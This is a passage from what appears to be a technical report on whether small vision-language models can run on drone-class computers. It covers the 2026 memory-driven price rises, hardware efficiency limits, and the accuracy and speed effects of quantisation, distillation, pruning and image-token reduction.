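The first row is from Thurrott's *IDC Says Global Memory Shortage Could Tank PC and Smartphone Sales*. The February price is from Popal and Jeronimo (2026), and the August figures are from Popal, Jeronimo and Reith's *Smartphone Shipments Set for Record 16.7% Drop in 2026* (2026). IDC raised its price forecast with each update, and the last is at least three and a half times the first. The expected end of the shortage also moved later. In February, Popal and Jeronimo expected memory prices to stabilise by mid-2027. In December, IDC expected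 relief only in the second half of 2028, and Gangwar mentions industry sources who think the shortage could last until 2029 or 2030.

For 2027, IDC expects the average phone price to rise another 16.5%, to $682, and shipments to fall another 12.6%, to 953 million. It expects shipments of the cheapest phones to fall fastest. Manufacturers shipped 533 million phones under $200 in 2025, and IDC now expects about 180 million in 2027. Its previous forecast for 2027 was 285 million, according to GeekRadar's *IDC cuts its 2027 forecast for sub-$200 phones by about 105 million* (2026). Popal and Jeronimo call phones under $100 "permanently uneconomical" because they don't expect memory to return to its old price.

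The rise in the average phone price overstates how much any particular phone has gone up. As GeekRadar points out, the average rises when cheap models disappear, even if no price changes. But IDC expects every major brand to raise its prices by 10–30%, so the shift towards expensive phones explains only part of the increase.

Embedded modules also became more expensive. In July 2026 NVIDIA raised the price of all 19 Jetson products that Notebookcheck lists, by between 33% and 101%, with no change to the hardware. The Orin NX 16 GB went from $599 to $999, and the AGX Orin 32 GB doubled to $1,799. The Jetson Nano, the oldest module, had fallen from $129 to $99 before rising to $199.

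NVIDIA didn't explain the rises. Industry observers blame memory costs, which are a likely cause but probably not the only one. The 4 GB Orin Nano went up by $150 and the 8 GB version by only $100, whereas memory costs alone would have raised the price of the 8 GB version more. NVIDIA did cite "memory supply constraints" when it raised the price of the DGX Spark, a desktop AI computer with 128 GB of memory, from $3,999 to $4,699, according to Overclock3D's *Nvidia raises DGX Spark price by $700 due to "memory supply constraints"*. In the same period, NVIDIA's data-centre customers faced increases of more than 15% on systems due to ship in early 2027, according to Fortune's *Nvidia customers notified about AI-related price hikes above 15%* (2026).

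The July 2026 price increases undid much of the earlier progress in bandwidth per dollar. At launch prices, bandwidth per dollar improved by about 10% a year between the Jetson Nano and the Orin Nano Super. At its July 2026 price, the Orin Nano Super offers only 29% more bandwidth per dollar than the Jetson Nano did in 2019, a gain of less than 4% a year before adjusting for inflation. If performance per dollar had improved by 30% a year, the rate Epoch AI found for leading AI chips, the equivalent of a $299 module from December 2024 would have cost about $200 by July 2026. The module actually cost $399, twice as much.

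Making up for a 33% price rise takes about one year if cost-effectiveness improves by 30% a year, and about three years if it improves by 10%. Both figures assume that prices stop rising now, which IDC's phone forecasts give little reason to expect.

Buyers can reduce the effect of the price increases by switching to other hardware. In *Nvidia Jetson price increase by up to 100%*, a thread on a forum for robotics developers, a Jetson user asks what others run their robots on and lists AMD, Intel and Raspberry Pi boards, phone-type chips from Qualcomm, and Chinese alternatives such as Rockchip. The user worries that the increases will put Jetsons out of reach of students and hobbyists and affect larger fleets. The alternative boards all need memory too, so buyers who switch avoid NVIDIA's margin but not the cost of memory.

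### How far conventional chips can go

If the shortage ends, physics will eventually limit further gains, though probably not soon. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) estimates the maximum efficiency of chips built with today's type of transistor. It adds up the minimum energy used by switching the transistors, charging the wires between them, and current leaking through transistors that are off. The central estimate is 4.7 × 10¹⁵ 4-bit operations per joule, about 200 times the efficiency of chips at the time.

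A 200-fold gain in efficiency would take about 16 years at 40% a year, the pace Epoch AI found for leading chips, or 23 years if efficiency doubles every three years. At those rates, efficiency would reach its limit around 2040 or later. The estimate is uncertain by a large factor, and progress could slow well before the limit.

*Predicting GPU performance* (Hobbhahn and Besiroglu, 2022) gives an earlier, less optimistic estimate. It predicts that the speed of a single graphics chip will level off between 2027 and 2035, at 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ 32-bit operations per second, because transistors will become too small to shrink further. That limit is about 1.1 to 11 times the speed of the fastest chip in Epoch AI's 2023 data, which reached about 0.9 × 10¹⁴. But it applies only to speed per chip. Drones have tight limits on power and price, and chips can keep improving in operations per watt and per dollar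 after their top speed levels off.

Neither estimate covers memory, which is probably the tighter limit for a small VLM. The 1 GB model from the device comparison has 2 billion parameters at 4 bits each. Reading it once takes about 0.04 joules if phone-type memory uses 5 picojoules per bit, a typical figure. The arithmetic for one token is about 4 billion operations, which take 0.003 joules at the Orin Nano Super's rated efficiency. Even if the arithmetic used no energy, the total would fall by less than a tenth.

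Present hardware uses far more energy than the minimum needed to read data from memory. Zhan and colleagues' 1-billion-parameter model, which takes about 1 GB, used roughly 0.66 joules per token, about 15 times the energy needed for reading and calculating combined. The rest keeps the board running while it waits for data. Better software and better-matched chips could therefore cut energy use substantially without better transistors.

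### Chips built around a single model

Specialisation has produced sudden gains before. In *AI Chip Architectures*, Peake recounts a 2018 lecture by the computer scientists John Hennessy and David Patterson. General-purpose processors were getting faster by 52% a year in the 1980s, but by only 3% a year by 2018. Google's first TPU, a chip designed for neural networks, nevertheless had 29 times the throughput of an ordinary processor on that work and 80 times the energy efficiency.

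A chip built for a single model avoids the memory bandwidth limit. The manufacturer fixes the model's parameters in the chip's wiring, so the chip never has to fetch them from memory. Taalas, a Canadian start-up, announced such a chip in February 2026. It runs Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight language model with 8 billion parameters, and Taalas reported a speed of about 17,000 tokens per second for one user.

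No drone needs 17,000 tokens per second, but the chip also uses little energy. At its reported 200 to 250 watts, it uses 0.01 to 0.015 joules per token, about a fiftieth of what Zhan and colleagues' much smaller model used on the Jetson. A chip of this kind also needs very little DRAM, so the memory shortage would hardly affect its price.

The Taalas chip would have to be smaller and draw less power. It covers about 815 square millimetres, close to the largest that a factory can make in one piece. If area shrank in proportion to the number of parameters, a chip for a 1-billion-parameter model would cover about 100 square millimetres, roughly the area of a phone processor. The real figure would be higher, because some of the circuitry doesn't shrink with the model, and a VLM also has to process images, which the Taalas chip does not do. Storing the parameters at very low precision also reduced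 the first chip's accuracy somewhat.

The price of a chip depends heavily on how many are made, because designing it and setting up production costs millions of dollars regardless of volume. A chip built to run a single model would therefore be cheap only if a mass-market product, such as a camera, toy or household robot, used the same chip. A civilian chip with a vision-language model built in, selling for tens of dollars, would be a good early sign of a jump.

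The other drawback is that the model can't be changed after the chip is made. Taalas says it can turn a new model into a chip in about two months, but a device already sold keeps the old one. How much that matters depends on how quickly better models of the same size appear.

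## How quickly small models improve

Small models have improved much faster than the small computers that run them. On text tests, models that fit on one gaming graphics card match the best models of 6 to 12 months earlier. The record for VLMs is shorter and less complete. They have improved quickly on broad tests, but shrinking them most harms the skills an inspection drone needs, such as locating an object or telling two similar objects apart.

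### Text models on one graphics card

Epoch AI found that the best models that run on a single top gaming card, NVIDIA's RTX 5090 (under $2,500), matched the best models available anywhere 6 to 12 months earlier. It compared them on four measures: GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions; MMLU-Pro, which tests knowledge across many subjects; the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several tests into one score; and LMArena, which ranks models by asking people which of two answers they prefer. On GPQA-Diamond, for example, OpenAI's o1 scored 75% in December 2024, and EXAONE 4.0, an open-weight model with 32 billion parameters, scored 74% in July 2025.

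Those data end in August 2025. In a newer comparison by Epoch AI, which covers open-weight models of any size, these models have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January 2026. Most of the leading open-weight models are far too big for a drone, but developers can use them to train smaller models.

A gaming card is a poor proxy for a drone's computer. NVIDIA rates the RTX 5090 at 575 watts and 32 GB of memory, compared with 25 watts and 8 GB for the Orin Nano Super. The smallest model in Epoch AI's data, Tencent's Hunyuan-4B, is closer to the size a drone's computer could run. It has 4.2 billion parameters and scored 61% on GPQA-Diamond in August 2025, about 11 months after frontier models reached that level. It scored only 52% on MMLU-Pro, a level frontier models had passed 17 to 20 months earlier.

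So the same model can look one year behind or nearly two, depending on the test. Epoch AI warns that developers are more likely to optimise small open models for specific benchmarks, which would make the real-world lag somewhat longer than the scores suggest. Hunyuan-4B's uneven results fit that explanation, but they also fit the simpler one that a small model has less room to store facts, and MMLU-Pro requires many of them.

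Models of a fixed size have still improved a lot. Mistral 7B scored 18% on GPQA-Diamond in October 2023, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. In May 2025, an 8-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had trained to imitate its much larger R1 scored 61%.

### A laptop with a fixed amount of memory

*Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* (2026), a community article on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, tracks models that run on the most expensive MacBook Pro, whose maximum memory stayed at 128 GB throughout. For each of five dates, it reports the Artificial Analysis index score of a top open-weight model that fits in the laptop's memory and generates at least 5 tokens per second.

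| Date | Model | Index score |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Llama 3 70B | 10 |
| October 2024 | Qwen 2.5 72B | 16 |
| March 2025 | Llama 3.3 70B | 14 |
| October 2025 | gpt-oss-120B | 33 |
| May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 47 |

The doubling time comes from the first and last scores:

> doubling time = months elapsed ÷ log₂(last score ÷ first score) = 24 ÷ log₂(4.7) ≈ 10.7 months

Five points are a weak basis for a trend, and the estimate depends on which two are used. October 2024 to October 2025 gives 11.5 months, and March 2025 to May 2026 gives 8. The March 2025 entry also does not follow the article's rule of picking the smartest model released by each date, because Qwen 2.5 72B was still available and scored higher. Correcting it changes the 8-month estimate to 9.

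The index's scale is a bigger problem. It stops at 100, so scores can't double many times the way bytes per second can. Going from 10 to 20 also may not be the same amount of progress as going from 40 to 80. The scores come from full-precision models on servers, and the article estimates that the compressed copy on a laptop usually scores 1 to 3 points lower.

Much of the gain came from mixture-of-experts models, which suit laptops better than drones. These models have many parameters but use only a small fraction of them for each token. gpt-oss-120B uses 5.1 billion of its 117 billion parameters at a time, so it generates text quickly on a machine with lots of memory and limited bandwidth. But the whole model still has to fit in memory, and DeepSeek V4 Flash takes up 81 GB, ten times the memory of an Orin Nano.

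Qwen3.6 27B is a better guide to what a drone might get. It uses all its parameters for every token, takes 15 GB of memory at 4 bits and scored 46, one point below DeepSeek V4 Flash. A year and a half earlier, the best laptop model needed about 40 GB and scored 16. But 15 GB is still nearly twice the memory of the Orin Nano. Part of the model's score also comes from reasoning, which means it writes out its working before it answers. At the 22 tokens per second that Zhan and colleagues' VLM managed on a Jetson, 1,000 tokens of working would take about 45 seconds, so a drone that needs an answer within a second couldn't use the gains from reasoning.

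There is a theoretical reason to expect small developers, at least, to keep catching up. Thompson's *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* compares two developers who each start by spending $1,000 on training. One increases its spending 3.6-fold every year and the other keeps it fixed. Both benefit from better algorithms (2.8-fold a year) and better hardware (1.4-fold), so effective training grows about 4-fold a year on the fixed budget and about 14-fold on the growing one. The performance gap widens at first, but each further multiplication of training improves performance less than the last, so after a few years the gap starts to shrink.

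Thompson's "meek" model is cheap to train but not necessarily small enough to run on a drone. The argument explains why many developers might soon have good models, but it is much less useful for predicting how good a 2-billion-parameter model can get.

### Intelligence per watt

A more useful measure for a battery-powered device would combine accuracy with power. *Intelligence per Watt* (Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues, 2025) defines one as the share of questions a model answers correctly divided by the average power the chip draws while answering.

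The study tested more than 20 "local" models, each using at most 20 billion parameters per token, on eight types of chip. The million-plus questions included 500,000 real ChatGPT prompts, 500,000 reasoning problems and two standard knowledge tests. For questions with a known answer, the model had to get it right. For open-ended chat, a second AI model judged whether the reply was at least as good as one from a much larger model.

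To measure progress, they paired each year's best local model with a leading chip from that year. The last column below is the power implied by their other two figures and is not in their results.

| Year | Model | Machine | Questions answered | Accuracy per watt | Implied power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Mixtral 8x7B | NVIDIA Quadro RTX 6000 | 23.2% | 0.00079 | 293 W |
| 2024 | Llama 3.1 8B | NVIDIA RTX 6000 Ada | 48.7% | 0.0018 | 271 W |
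| 2025 | gpt-oss-120B | Apple M4 Max | 71.3% | 0.0042 | 171 W |

Accuracy per watt rose 5.3-fold in two years. Saad-Falcon and colleagues attribute a factor of 3.1 to better models and 1.7 to better hardware. These factors are just the ratios of the accuracies (71.3 ÷ 23.2) and the power draws (293 ÷ 171).

This makes the result hard to extrapolate. Accuracy can't go above 100%, so on this set of questions better models can add at most another factor of 1.4. After that, all further gains would have to come from lower power. The hardware factor is also uncertain. This comparison implies that the M4 Max draws 171 watts, but the same paper's results for the Qwen3 models imply about 350. If 350 were right here too, the hardware would have got worse per watt.

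Accuracy per joule, which also rises when answers come faster, improved 18-fold over 16 months. Models contributed a factor of about 3 and hardware a factor of 5.9. But the appendix tracking this trend lists data-centre chips such as NVIDIA's H100 and H200, which have fast stacked memory that small modules lack, so the hardware factor for drone computers was probably much smaller.

Saad-Falcon and colleagues note that their study is also text-only. They expect images to change the balance between reading the input and writing the answer, and their measurements leave out the energy a VLM uses to process images. The machines are far larger than anything a small drone could carry, and gpt-oss-120B needs about 63 GB of memory. The 2025 model closest to drone size, Qwen3-4B, answered about 50% of the questions. That roughly equals the best local result of 2024, from a model with twice as many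 parameters, which still suggests rapid progress at small sizes.

#### The phone test

One appendix tests a phone, which is much more like a drone's computer. The iPhone 16 Pro has 8 GB of memory, 60 GB/s of bandwidth and a peak chip power of about 12 watts. These are the results for Qwen3-4B at 4 bits:

| | iPhone 16 Pro | Apple M4 Max |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 38.0% | 44.5% |
| Power | 9.5 W | 240 W |
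| Time per question | 36.8 s | 3.5 s |
| Energy per question (power × time) | 350 J | 840 J |

The phone gets seven times as much accuracy per watt, but that metric is misleading here because it ignores speed, so a slow chip with a low power draw scores well. Per joule, the phone's advantage is only a factor of two over the M4 Max and 1.3 over an NVIDIA workstation card. An inspection drone could spare 350 joules per question (Zhan and colleagues' VLM used 291 for a long description), but 37 seconds is a long time to wait for an answer.

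The phone also lost 6.5 percentage points of accuracy while running the same model at the same nominal precision. Saad-Falcon and colleagues attribute this to the phone's 4-bit format and limited memory. A model's scores on a server can therefore overstate its accuracy on a small device.

### Small vision-language models

Small VLMs seem to follow the text trend on broad tests. The usual benchmark is MMMU, a set of university-level questions about diagrams, charts and photographs. *Firebolt-VL* (2026) lists IDEFICS, a 9-billion-parameter VLM from 2023, at 18.4%, which is about chance level. Alibaba reported that its Qwen2-VL-2B scored 41.1% in the late summer of 2024 and its Qwen2.5-VL-3B scored 53.1% in January 2025. OpenAI's GPT-4V, the leading VLM of November 2023, scored about 57%. A VLM with under 4 billion parameters therefore nearly matched it 14 months later, a lag similar to the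 11 to 20 months for Hunyuan-4B on text.

Results on other image tests are less encouraging. The table shows slightly larger models because their scores on the same tests are easier to compare. The IDEFICS scores come from *Firebolt-VL* and the rest from *Balancing Saliency and Coverage* (2026). MMBench consists of multiple-choice questions on many topics, POPE tests whether a model can tell if a named object is in the picture, and GQA covers objects' properties and how they relate.

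| Model | Year | MMBench | POPE | GQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDEFICS 9B | 2023 | 45.3 | 81.9 | – |
| LLaVA-NeXT 7B | 2024 | 63.9 | 87.7 | 62.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 2025 | 82.9 | 87.0 | 61.0 |

MMBench scores nearly doubled in two years, while POPE and GQA scores didn't improve at all between 2024 and 2025. The models may have gotten better at reasoning and following instructions without seeing much better. The tests could also be at fault, since GQA normally marks an answer wrong if its wording differs from the expected one. The two sources may also use slightly different versions of MMBench. A forecast based only on MMBench would predict much faster progress than one based only on GQA.

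Models with about half a billion parameters are still improving too. *VisionPsy-Nano* (Hashmi, Zolfaghari and colleagues, 2026) raised the average score of a 460-million-parameter VLM over 17 benchmarks from 54.9 to 62.3 through further training alone. This was the highest score among openly released models of that size, which suggests that even very small models had not reached their limit.

### Quantisation

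Better training improves a model without changing its size. Compression, most commonly by quantisation, makes an existing model smaller, usually with some loss of accuracy.

Developers normally release parameters as 16-bit numbers, which can take about 65,000 values, while 4-bit numbers can take only 16. To convert parameters to 4 bits, the software takes a small group of them, finds the range they cover, spaces 16 levels across it and replaces each parameter with the number of its nearest level. It stores the group's scale so the chip can turn the level numbers back into approximate parameters. The rounding errors stay small unless a group contains an outlier, which stretches the range and squeezes the others onto a few levels.

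More careful methods lose less accuracy. One protects the roughly 1% of parameters that matter most. Another rounds the parameters in sequence and adjusts the remaining ones to cancel out the errors so far. *Towards Understanding Best Practices for Quantization of Vision-Language Models* (Das, La and colleagues, 2026) compared these two methods with plain rounding on two VLMs. Plain rounding needed roughly 6 to 10 bits per parameter, depending on the task, to stay close to the original accuracy. The careful methods needed 3.5 to 4.5, so storing a VLM at 4 bits should reduce accuracy only slightly. Both VLMs date from 2023, though, and newer models may tolerate less rounding.

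Accuracy falls faster at lower precision. *Bi-VLM* (2025) stored an 11-billion-parameter VLM at about 1 bit per parameter, and its score on a perception test fell by 46%. *ActQuant* (2026) tested a middle case from robotics, a vision-language-action model, which is a VLM that outputs a robot's movements instead of text. Using about 2.7 bits per parameter shrank the model from 14.3 GB to 2.7 GB, and the robot's success rate on simulated household tasks fell from 96.9% to 92.1%. With plain rounding, the success rate fell to 4.5%.

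*LoopQ* (2026) found less benefit from specialised methods. In more than 180,000 simulated robot runs with four such models, plain rounding at 3 bits lost only about 5 points, the same as *ActQuant*'s method. The difference could come from the slightly higher precision or from a weak baseline in the earlier work. *LoopQ* also found that when the scene differed from the training data, the specialised methods lost 2.3 to 4.2 points at 4 bits that did not show up on the standard test. A drone over an unfamiliar landscape would also face scenes that differ from its training data.

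*LoopQ*'s most important result for drones is that quantisation cut peak memory by a factor of two to three but did not make the models faster on either a data-centre chip or the Jetson AGX Thor, NVIDIA's large robotics module. In the model that *LoopQ* examined most closely, arithmetic limited the speed of the compressed part, and the part limited by memory bandwidth stayed at 16 bits. Saad-Falcon and colleagues found much larger savings for text models, where going from 16 to 4 bits cut energy use by a factor of 3 to 3.5 and lowered accuracy by about 2.5 points each time the number of bits was halved. Text models probably benefit more because they write long answers, which depend on memory bandwidth. Quantisation can therefore help a VLM fit on a cheaper module without getting it much closer to one short answer per second.

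Researchers disagree about which part of a VLM is most sensitive to being stored at fewer bits. Das and colleagues found that it was the language part when a model answered questions. *Activation Outliers Matter* (2026) found that the vision part was more sensitive at 4 bits, perhaps because its method also rounded the intermediate results of each calculation, which include extreme outliers in the vision part. A developer can avoid the problem by storing the vision part at 8 bits and everything else at 4. In one of Das and colleagues' models, the vision part holds only 4.3% of the parameters, so this makes the model about 4% larger than storing everything at 4 bits. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Are We From On-Device VLM Inference?*, used this kind of mixture in most of their tests on phones and small boards. They concluded that delay and heat are barriers on recent devices,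 but that memory may no longer be one.

### Distillation

In distillation, a large "teacher" model helps to train a small "student". *GenRecal* (2025) describes two main approaches for VLMs. In one, the teacher writes questions and answers about a large set of images, and the student trains on them like any other data. In the other, the student learns to copy the teacher's internal signals, such as the probability it gives to each possible next word. These signals carry more information than the answer alone. If the teacher gives a brown patch on a pylon a high probability of being rust, a lower one of being old paint and almost none of being a bird, the student learns all three probabilities from one picture.

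A very small student model may not imitate a very large teacher model well. *LLaVA-CKD* (2026) adds a medium-sized model between them to address this, and reports competitive results for students built on language models of 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters.

Hashmi and colleagues used a 27-billion-parameter teacher model to help train a 460-million-parameter student. The teacher generated questions about images, recorded where the student failed, and produced extra training examples aimed at those failures. In all four areas measured, these examples improved the student more than the same amount of general training data did. At 4 bits the student takes about 0.23 GB and the teacher about 13.5 GB. The student improved by 7.4 points with no change in its speed or memory use, although part of that gain came from ordinary training data and not from the teacher.

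Distillation does not impose a fixed loss of accuracy, because the student is a separate model that can keep improving. Distillation also links the progress of small models to that of large ones. The teacher in this case was an open-weight model, so a developer can do the same without permission from a leading AI company.

The tests also failed to detect a serious fault in small VLMs, which sometimes fall into a "doom loop" and repeat the same words without stopping. Most benchmarks require answers of only a few words, which are too short for a loop to develop. Hashmi and colleagues trained their model to avoid loops, but a buyer couldn't have known from a high benchmark score alone whether a model had this problem.

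### Pruning

Pruning deletes the parameters that contribute least, as estimated by a score such as each parameter's size. Deleting parameters individually leaves scattered gaps that many chips can't exploit. Developers therefore often remove whole blocks, or use a regular pattern that some chips can skip, such as two out of every four parameters.

*Prune Once* (2026) applied the two-in-four pattern to a large image encoder, the kind of component that turns a picture into numbers for a VLM. Memory fell from 4.71 to 2.65 GB and processing time from 17.2 to 10.3 milliseconds. But average accuracy fell from 80.8% to 64.2%, and this was the best result among the pruning methods compared. *SlimVLM* (2026) removed larger structures from a 13-billion-parameter VLM. The model lost 3.6% of its average score with 20% pruned and about 15% with 40% pruned.

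Quantising to 4 bits saves 75% of the memory and often lowers accuracy by only a few points, so it is a much better way to save memory than pruning. But pruning also reduces the amount of arithmetic, which quantisation did not speed up in *LoopQ*'s tests on the Jetson.

### Fewer image tokens

A VLM cuts a picture into patches and turns them into tokens, often more than a thousand. These usually make up most of its input, and when the answer is short, processing them usually takes up most of the wait. Software can discard the tokens that look least relevant to the question or merge similar ones, such as those for a blank sky. *When LLaVA Meets Objects* (2026) notes that images contain more redundancy than text, so there is more to remove.

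Hashmi and colleagues report the largest speed-up. On a Google Pixel 9 phone, their standard model took 138 seconds to produce its first token after receiving a 512 × 512 pixel image. A version trained to use 64 image tokens instead of 1,088 took 6.1 seconds, 23 times faster, and its average score fell only from 62.3 to 61.4. However, the comparison overstates the benefit of token reduction, because the standard model enlarges small images before processing them, so many of the 1,088 tokens carried no extra detail.

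*Balancing Saliency and Coverage* shows that the effect of dropping tokens depends on the model. The older LLaVA-NeXT kept about 95% of its score after losing 94% of its 2,880 tokens. Qwen2.5-VL, which starts with fewer tokens, lost about 11 points on GQA after dropping only 60% of them. Newer models that already use their tokens efficiently can drop fewer without losing accuracy, so they may not match the large reductions reported in older papers.

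### Where the losses fall

An average score can hide a large loss on one kind of task. *Can Visual Input Be Compressed?* (2025) removed two thirds of the image tokens from an 8-billion-parameter VLM. With the best method, the average score rose slightly, but only because the score on an instruction-following test rose by 13%. Scores on most of the vision tests fell.

In *Downscaling Intelligence*, Endo and Yeung-Levy (2025) tested what vision-language models lose as they shrink. They built four models with the same vision part and training data, and changed only the size of the language part, from 8 billion parameters down to 0.6 billion. Scores fell most on tasks that depend on looking closely at the image, and only modestly on general-knowledge questions.

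Token reduction and pruning show a similar pattern. *Disagree to Prune* (2026) compared methods that keep only 2.5% of the image tokens. The table shows the loss, as a percentage of the original score, on a broad test and on one that needs finer detail.

| Change to the model | Broad test | Test that needs detail | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language part cut from 8 billion to 0.6 billion parameters | General knowledge: modest loss | Locating objects: −48% | Endo and Yeung-Levy |
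| Half of an image encoder's parameters removed | Common objects: −16% | Flower species: −30% | *Prune Once* |
| 2.5% of image tokens kept, with an existing method (ZOO-Prune) | General questions: −21% | Reading documents: −78% | *Disagree to Prune* |
| A third of image tokens kept, at random | Is the object there? −1% | Maths problems with pictures: −23% | *Can Visual Input Be Compressed?* |

Removing image tokens makes small text and fine distinctions harder for the model to read, because they may depend on only a few patches. The model will still notice a pylon after losing most of the many tokens it fills, but the pylon's number plate might fill only one or two. Small objects in wide aerial photographs have the same problem, although none of these experiments used aerial images.

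Another reason models get worse at locating objects is that discarding tokens breaks up the grid the model uses to tell where each patch was. *Nüwa* (2026) tested token-reduction methods on 12 datasets and found that all of them made models worse at locating objects. Averaging neighbouring tokens, which keeps the grid intact, worked best on those tasks. On general questions, elaborate methods did little better than simple ones.

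The evidence on rare categories is thinner. None of these experiments measured rare objects separately from common ones, and the flower result is about species that look alike. Endo and Yeung-Levy think a VLM has to learn many separate visual skills, and that a small one has room for fewer of them. If so, shrinking a model would probably first remove the skills that training exercises least, which would make rare categories vulnerable. Their exception fits this idea. The smallest model still did very well on ImageNet, which tests naming the main object in a photograph. That task is visually easy and made up a large part of the training data.

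Researchers have already recovered some of the losses. *VLM-Pruner* (2025) reports that its token-reduction method holds up well on locating objects and reading text, where *Nüwa* found that such methods generally do not. The method in *Disagree to Prune* lost 8% on documents where ZOO-Prune lost 78%, although it still lost 23% on charts. Endo and Yeung-Levy trained a small VLM to write down the visual details relevant to each question before a second model worked out the answer. Their system beat an earlier two-stage system whose vision module was about 12 times larger, but writing out the details would slow it down on a drone.

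Lowering image resolution to save time is not always worthwhile either. Yang and colleagues tested six VLMs at different image sizes and found that each task had a resolution at which accuracy improved a lot for a modest extra delay. An inspection firm could use few tokens to check whether a photograph shows a pylon and many more to check whether an insulator is cracked.

The text trend is therefore a reasonable guide to when a small VLM can describe a scene or name its main object. Its dates are probably too early for finding a small object in a wide view, reading a faded label or telling apart two similar models of equipment. Those skills depend on image resolution and processing time as well as better training, so the slow improvement in small computers limits them more.

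## Tests of vision-language models on drone-class computers

Researchers have timed several small vision-language models (VLMs) on computers that a drone can carry, and others have tested the accuracy of VLMs on aerial photographs. In the timing tests, replies mostly take seconds and use very little energy. In the accuracy tests, small models are good at recognising objects but bad at counting them or telling which way they face. The two kinds of test rarely use the same models, so it is unclear how accurate the fastest models are or how fast the most accurate ones would run on a drone.

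### One small model in detail

Azimi and colleagues ran SmolVLM, an open-weight VLM with 256 million parameters, on a Jetson whose specifications match the 16 GB Orin NX. They asked it inspection questions about 70 frames of power-line video and 150 photographs of damaged concrete, and measured the board's power draw ten times a second. They compared running the whole model on the drone's computer, running it on a server, and having the drone process the image and a server write the answer.

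| Where the model ran | Computing time | Energy used on the drone's computer | Peak graphics memory on the drone | Total time, poor link (2.1 Mbit/s) | Total time, good link (43.5 Mbit/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone | 2.76 s | 26 J | 854 MB | 2.8 s | 2.7 s |
| Server | 0.72 s | Not counted | None | 3.9 s | 0.8 s |
| Split | 2.09 s | 15 J | 472 MB | 3.6 s | 2.2 s |

The 26 joules per question, an average of 9.4 watts, is the module's total energy use. That includes what it would have used while idle, so the extra energy per question is lower. The model takes nearly three times as long as the illustrative target of one second per answer.

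Processing the image takes much of the time. SmolVLM rescales every photograph to 2,048 pixels on its longer side, cuts it into 512-pixel squares and adds a small copy of the whole picture. A square photograph becomes 17 pieces and one twice as wide as tall becomes 9, with 64 tokens for each piece. The amount of work therefore depends on the photograph's shape, not its resolution. In the split arrangement, processing the image took 1.41 seconds on the drone, about half the time the whole model needed there.

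Rescaling also removes detail. In a photograph 8,000 pixels wide, a car 20 pixels long shrinks to about 5 pixels before the model processes it.

Azimi and colleagues tested how quickly SmolVLM answers but left accuracy for future work. The power-line frames also came from simulated flights. If the board was an Orin NX 16 GB, it cost $999 in July 2026, about as much as a cheap drone. SmolVLM would fit in the memory of a cheaper module but would probably run more slowly.

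### When a server is faster

The average photograph was 821 kilobytes, or about 6.6 megabits, so the time to get an answer from the server is roughly:

> server time = 0.72 seconds + 6.6 megabits ÷ link speed

Getting an answer from the server takes as long as running the model onboard, 2.76 seconds, when the link speed is about 3.2 megabits per second. A working 4G connection is usually much faster, so onboard inference is quicker only when the link is poor. The server used about 150 joules per question, nearly six times as much as the onboard Jetson, but none of it came from the drone's battery.

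Larger photographs favour running the model on the drone because they take longer to send. The biggest in the set were over 20 megabytes and would take about 2.5 seconds to send even at 65 megabits per second, the fastest average speed in the test. But the drone could avoid most of that delay by shrinking the photograph before sending it, since the model shrinks it anyway.

The split arrangement was never the fastest. It used 11 joules less per question, which hardly affects a flight battery, and cut peak graphics memory by 45%, which could matter if the same chip also runs a detector and navigation software.

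### Is reading or writing the bottleneck?

Two groups seem to disagree about whether input or output takes most of the time and energy. Williams, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *LiteVLA-H*, timed a 256-million-parameter model on the AGX Orin, NVIDIA's large module. Processing the input took 47.8 of the 50.65 milliseconds needed for a one-token reply, or 94%, and they concluded that input dominates. Zhan and colleagues measured five VLMs with 1 to 4 billion parameters and concluded that output dominates, at 86–97% of the energy.

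Most of the disagreement comes from answer length. Zhan and colleagues got the 86–97% range from full descriptions, which ran to about 400 tokens for their smallest model, not from the one-word answers they also tested.

The two sets of results can be put on the same scale by working out how long an answer has to be before writing it takes as long as reading the input:

> break-even length = time to read the input ÷ time per written token

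The first row below uses figures from Williams and colleagues, and the others use Zhan and colleagues' figures for a Jetson Orin NX.

| Model | Image size | Time to read the input | Time per written token | Break-even length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 million parameters | Not given | 0.048 s | 1.4 ms | 34 tokens |
| 1 billion | 448 × 448 pixels | 1.8 s | 45 ms | 40 tokens |
| 3 billion | 224 × 224 | 1.6 s | 161 ms | 10 tokens |
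| 3 billion | 448 × 448 | 6.3 s | 163 ms | 39 tokens |
| 3 billion | 896 × 896 | 18.7 s | 145 ms | 129 tokens |

A one-token reply is far below the break-even length in every row and a 400-token description is far above it, so both groups are right about the replies they measured.

The break-even length depends more on image resolution than on model size. A bigger model takes longer to read and to write, and the break-even length is similar for three models that differ twelvefold in size. The 3-billion-parameter model uses more tokens for a bigger picture, so its break-even length rises from 10 tokens to 129 as resolution increases. The 1-billion-parameter model first shrinks every picture to the same size, so its reading time hardly changes.

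The choice between time and energy as the metric explains little. Williams and colleagues measured time and Zhan and colleagues emphasised energy, but each model's power draw barely varied, so a stage that takes 90% of the time also uses about 90% of the energy. The more important difference is that Williams and colleagues focused on how soon the first token arrives, while Zhan and colleagues focused on the energy used to produce the whole reply.

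The 1.4 milliseconds per token from Williams and colleagues is probably too low, or at least incomplete. Their one-sentence reply took 149.9 milliseconds, 99 more than the one-token reply. At 1.4 milliseconds per token, that difference would be about 70 tokens, which is a very long sentence. Yet three sentences took only 15 milliseconds more than one, so longer replies may take some fixed extra time. Input processing was about a third of the time for a one-sentence reply, so even in their test it takes most of the time only for the very shortest replies.

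Their model also answered about 50 times faster than SmolVLM did for Azimi and colleagues, though the two models have the same number of parameters. The AGX Orin is perhaps two or three times faster than the Orin NX, so the difference in boards can't explain most of the gap. The most likely explanation is that the faster model processed much less image data. Its image encoder took 18 milliseconds, while SmolVLM's image stage took 1.41 seconds to process up to 17 squares. If so, the faster model loses small details.

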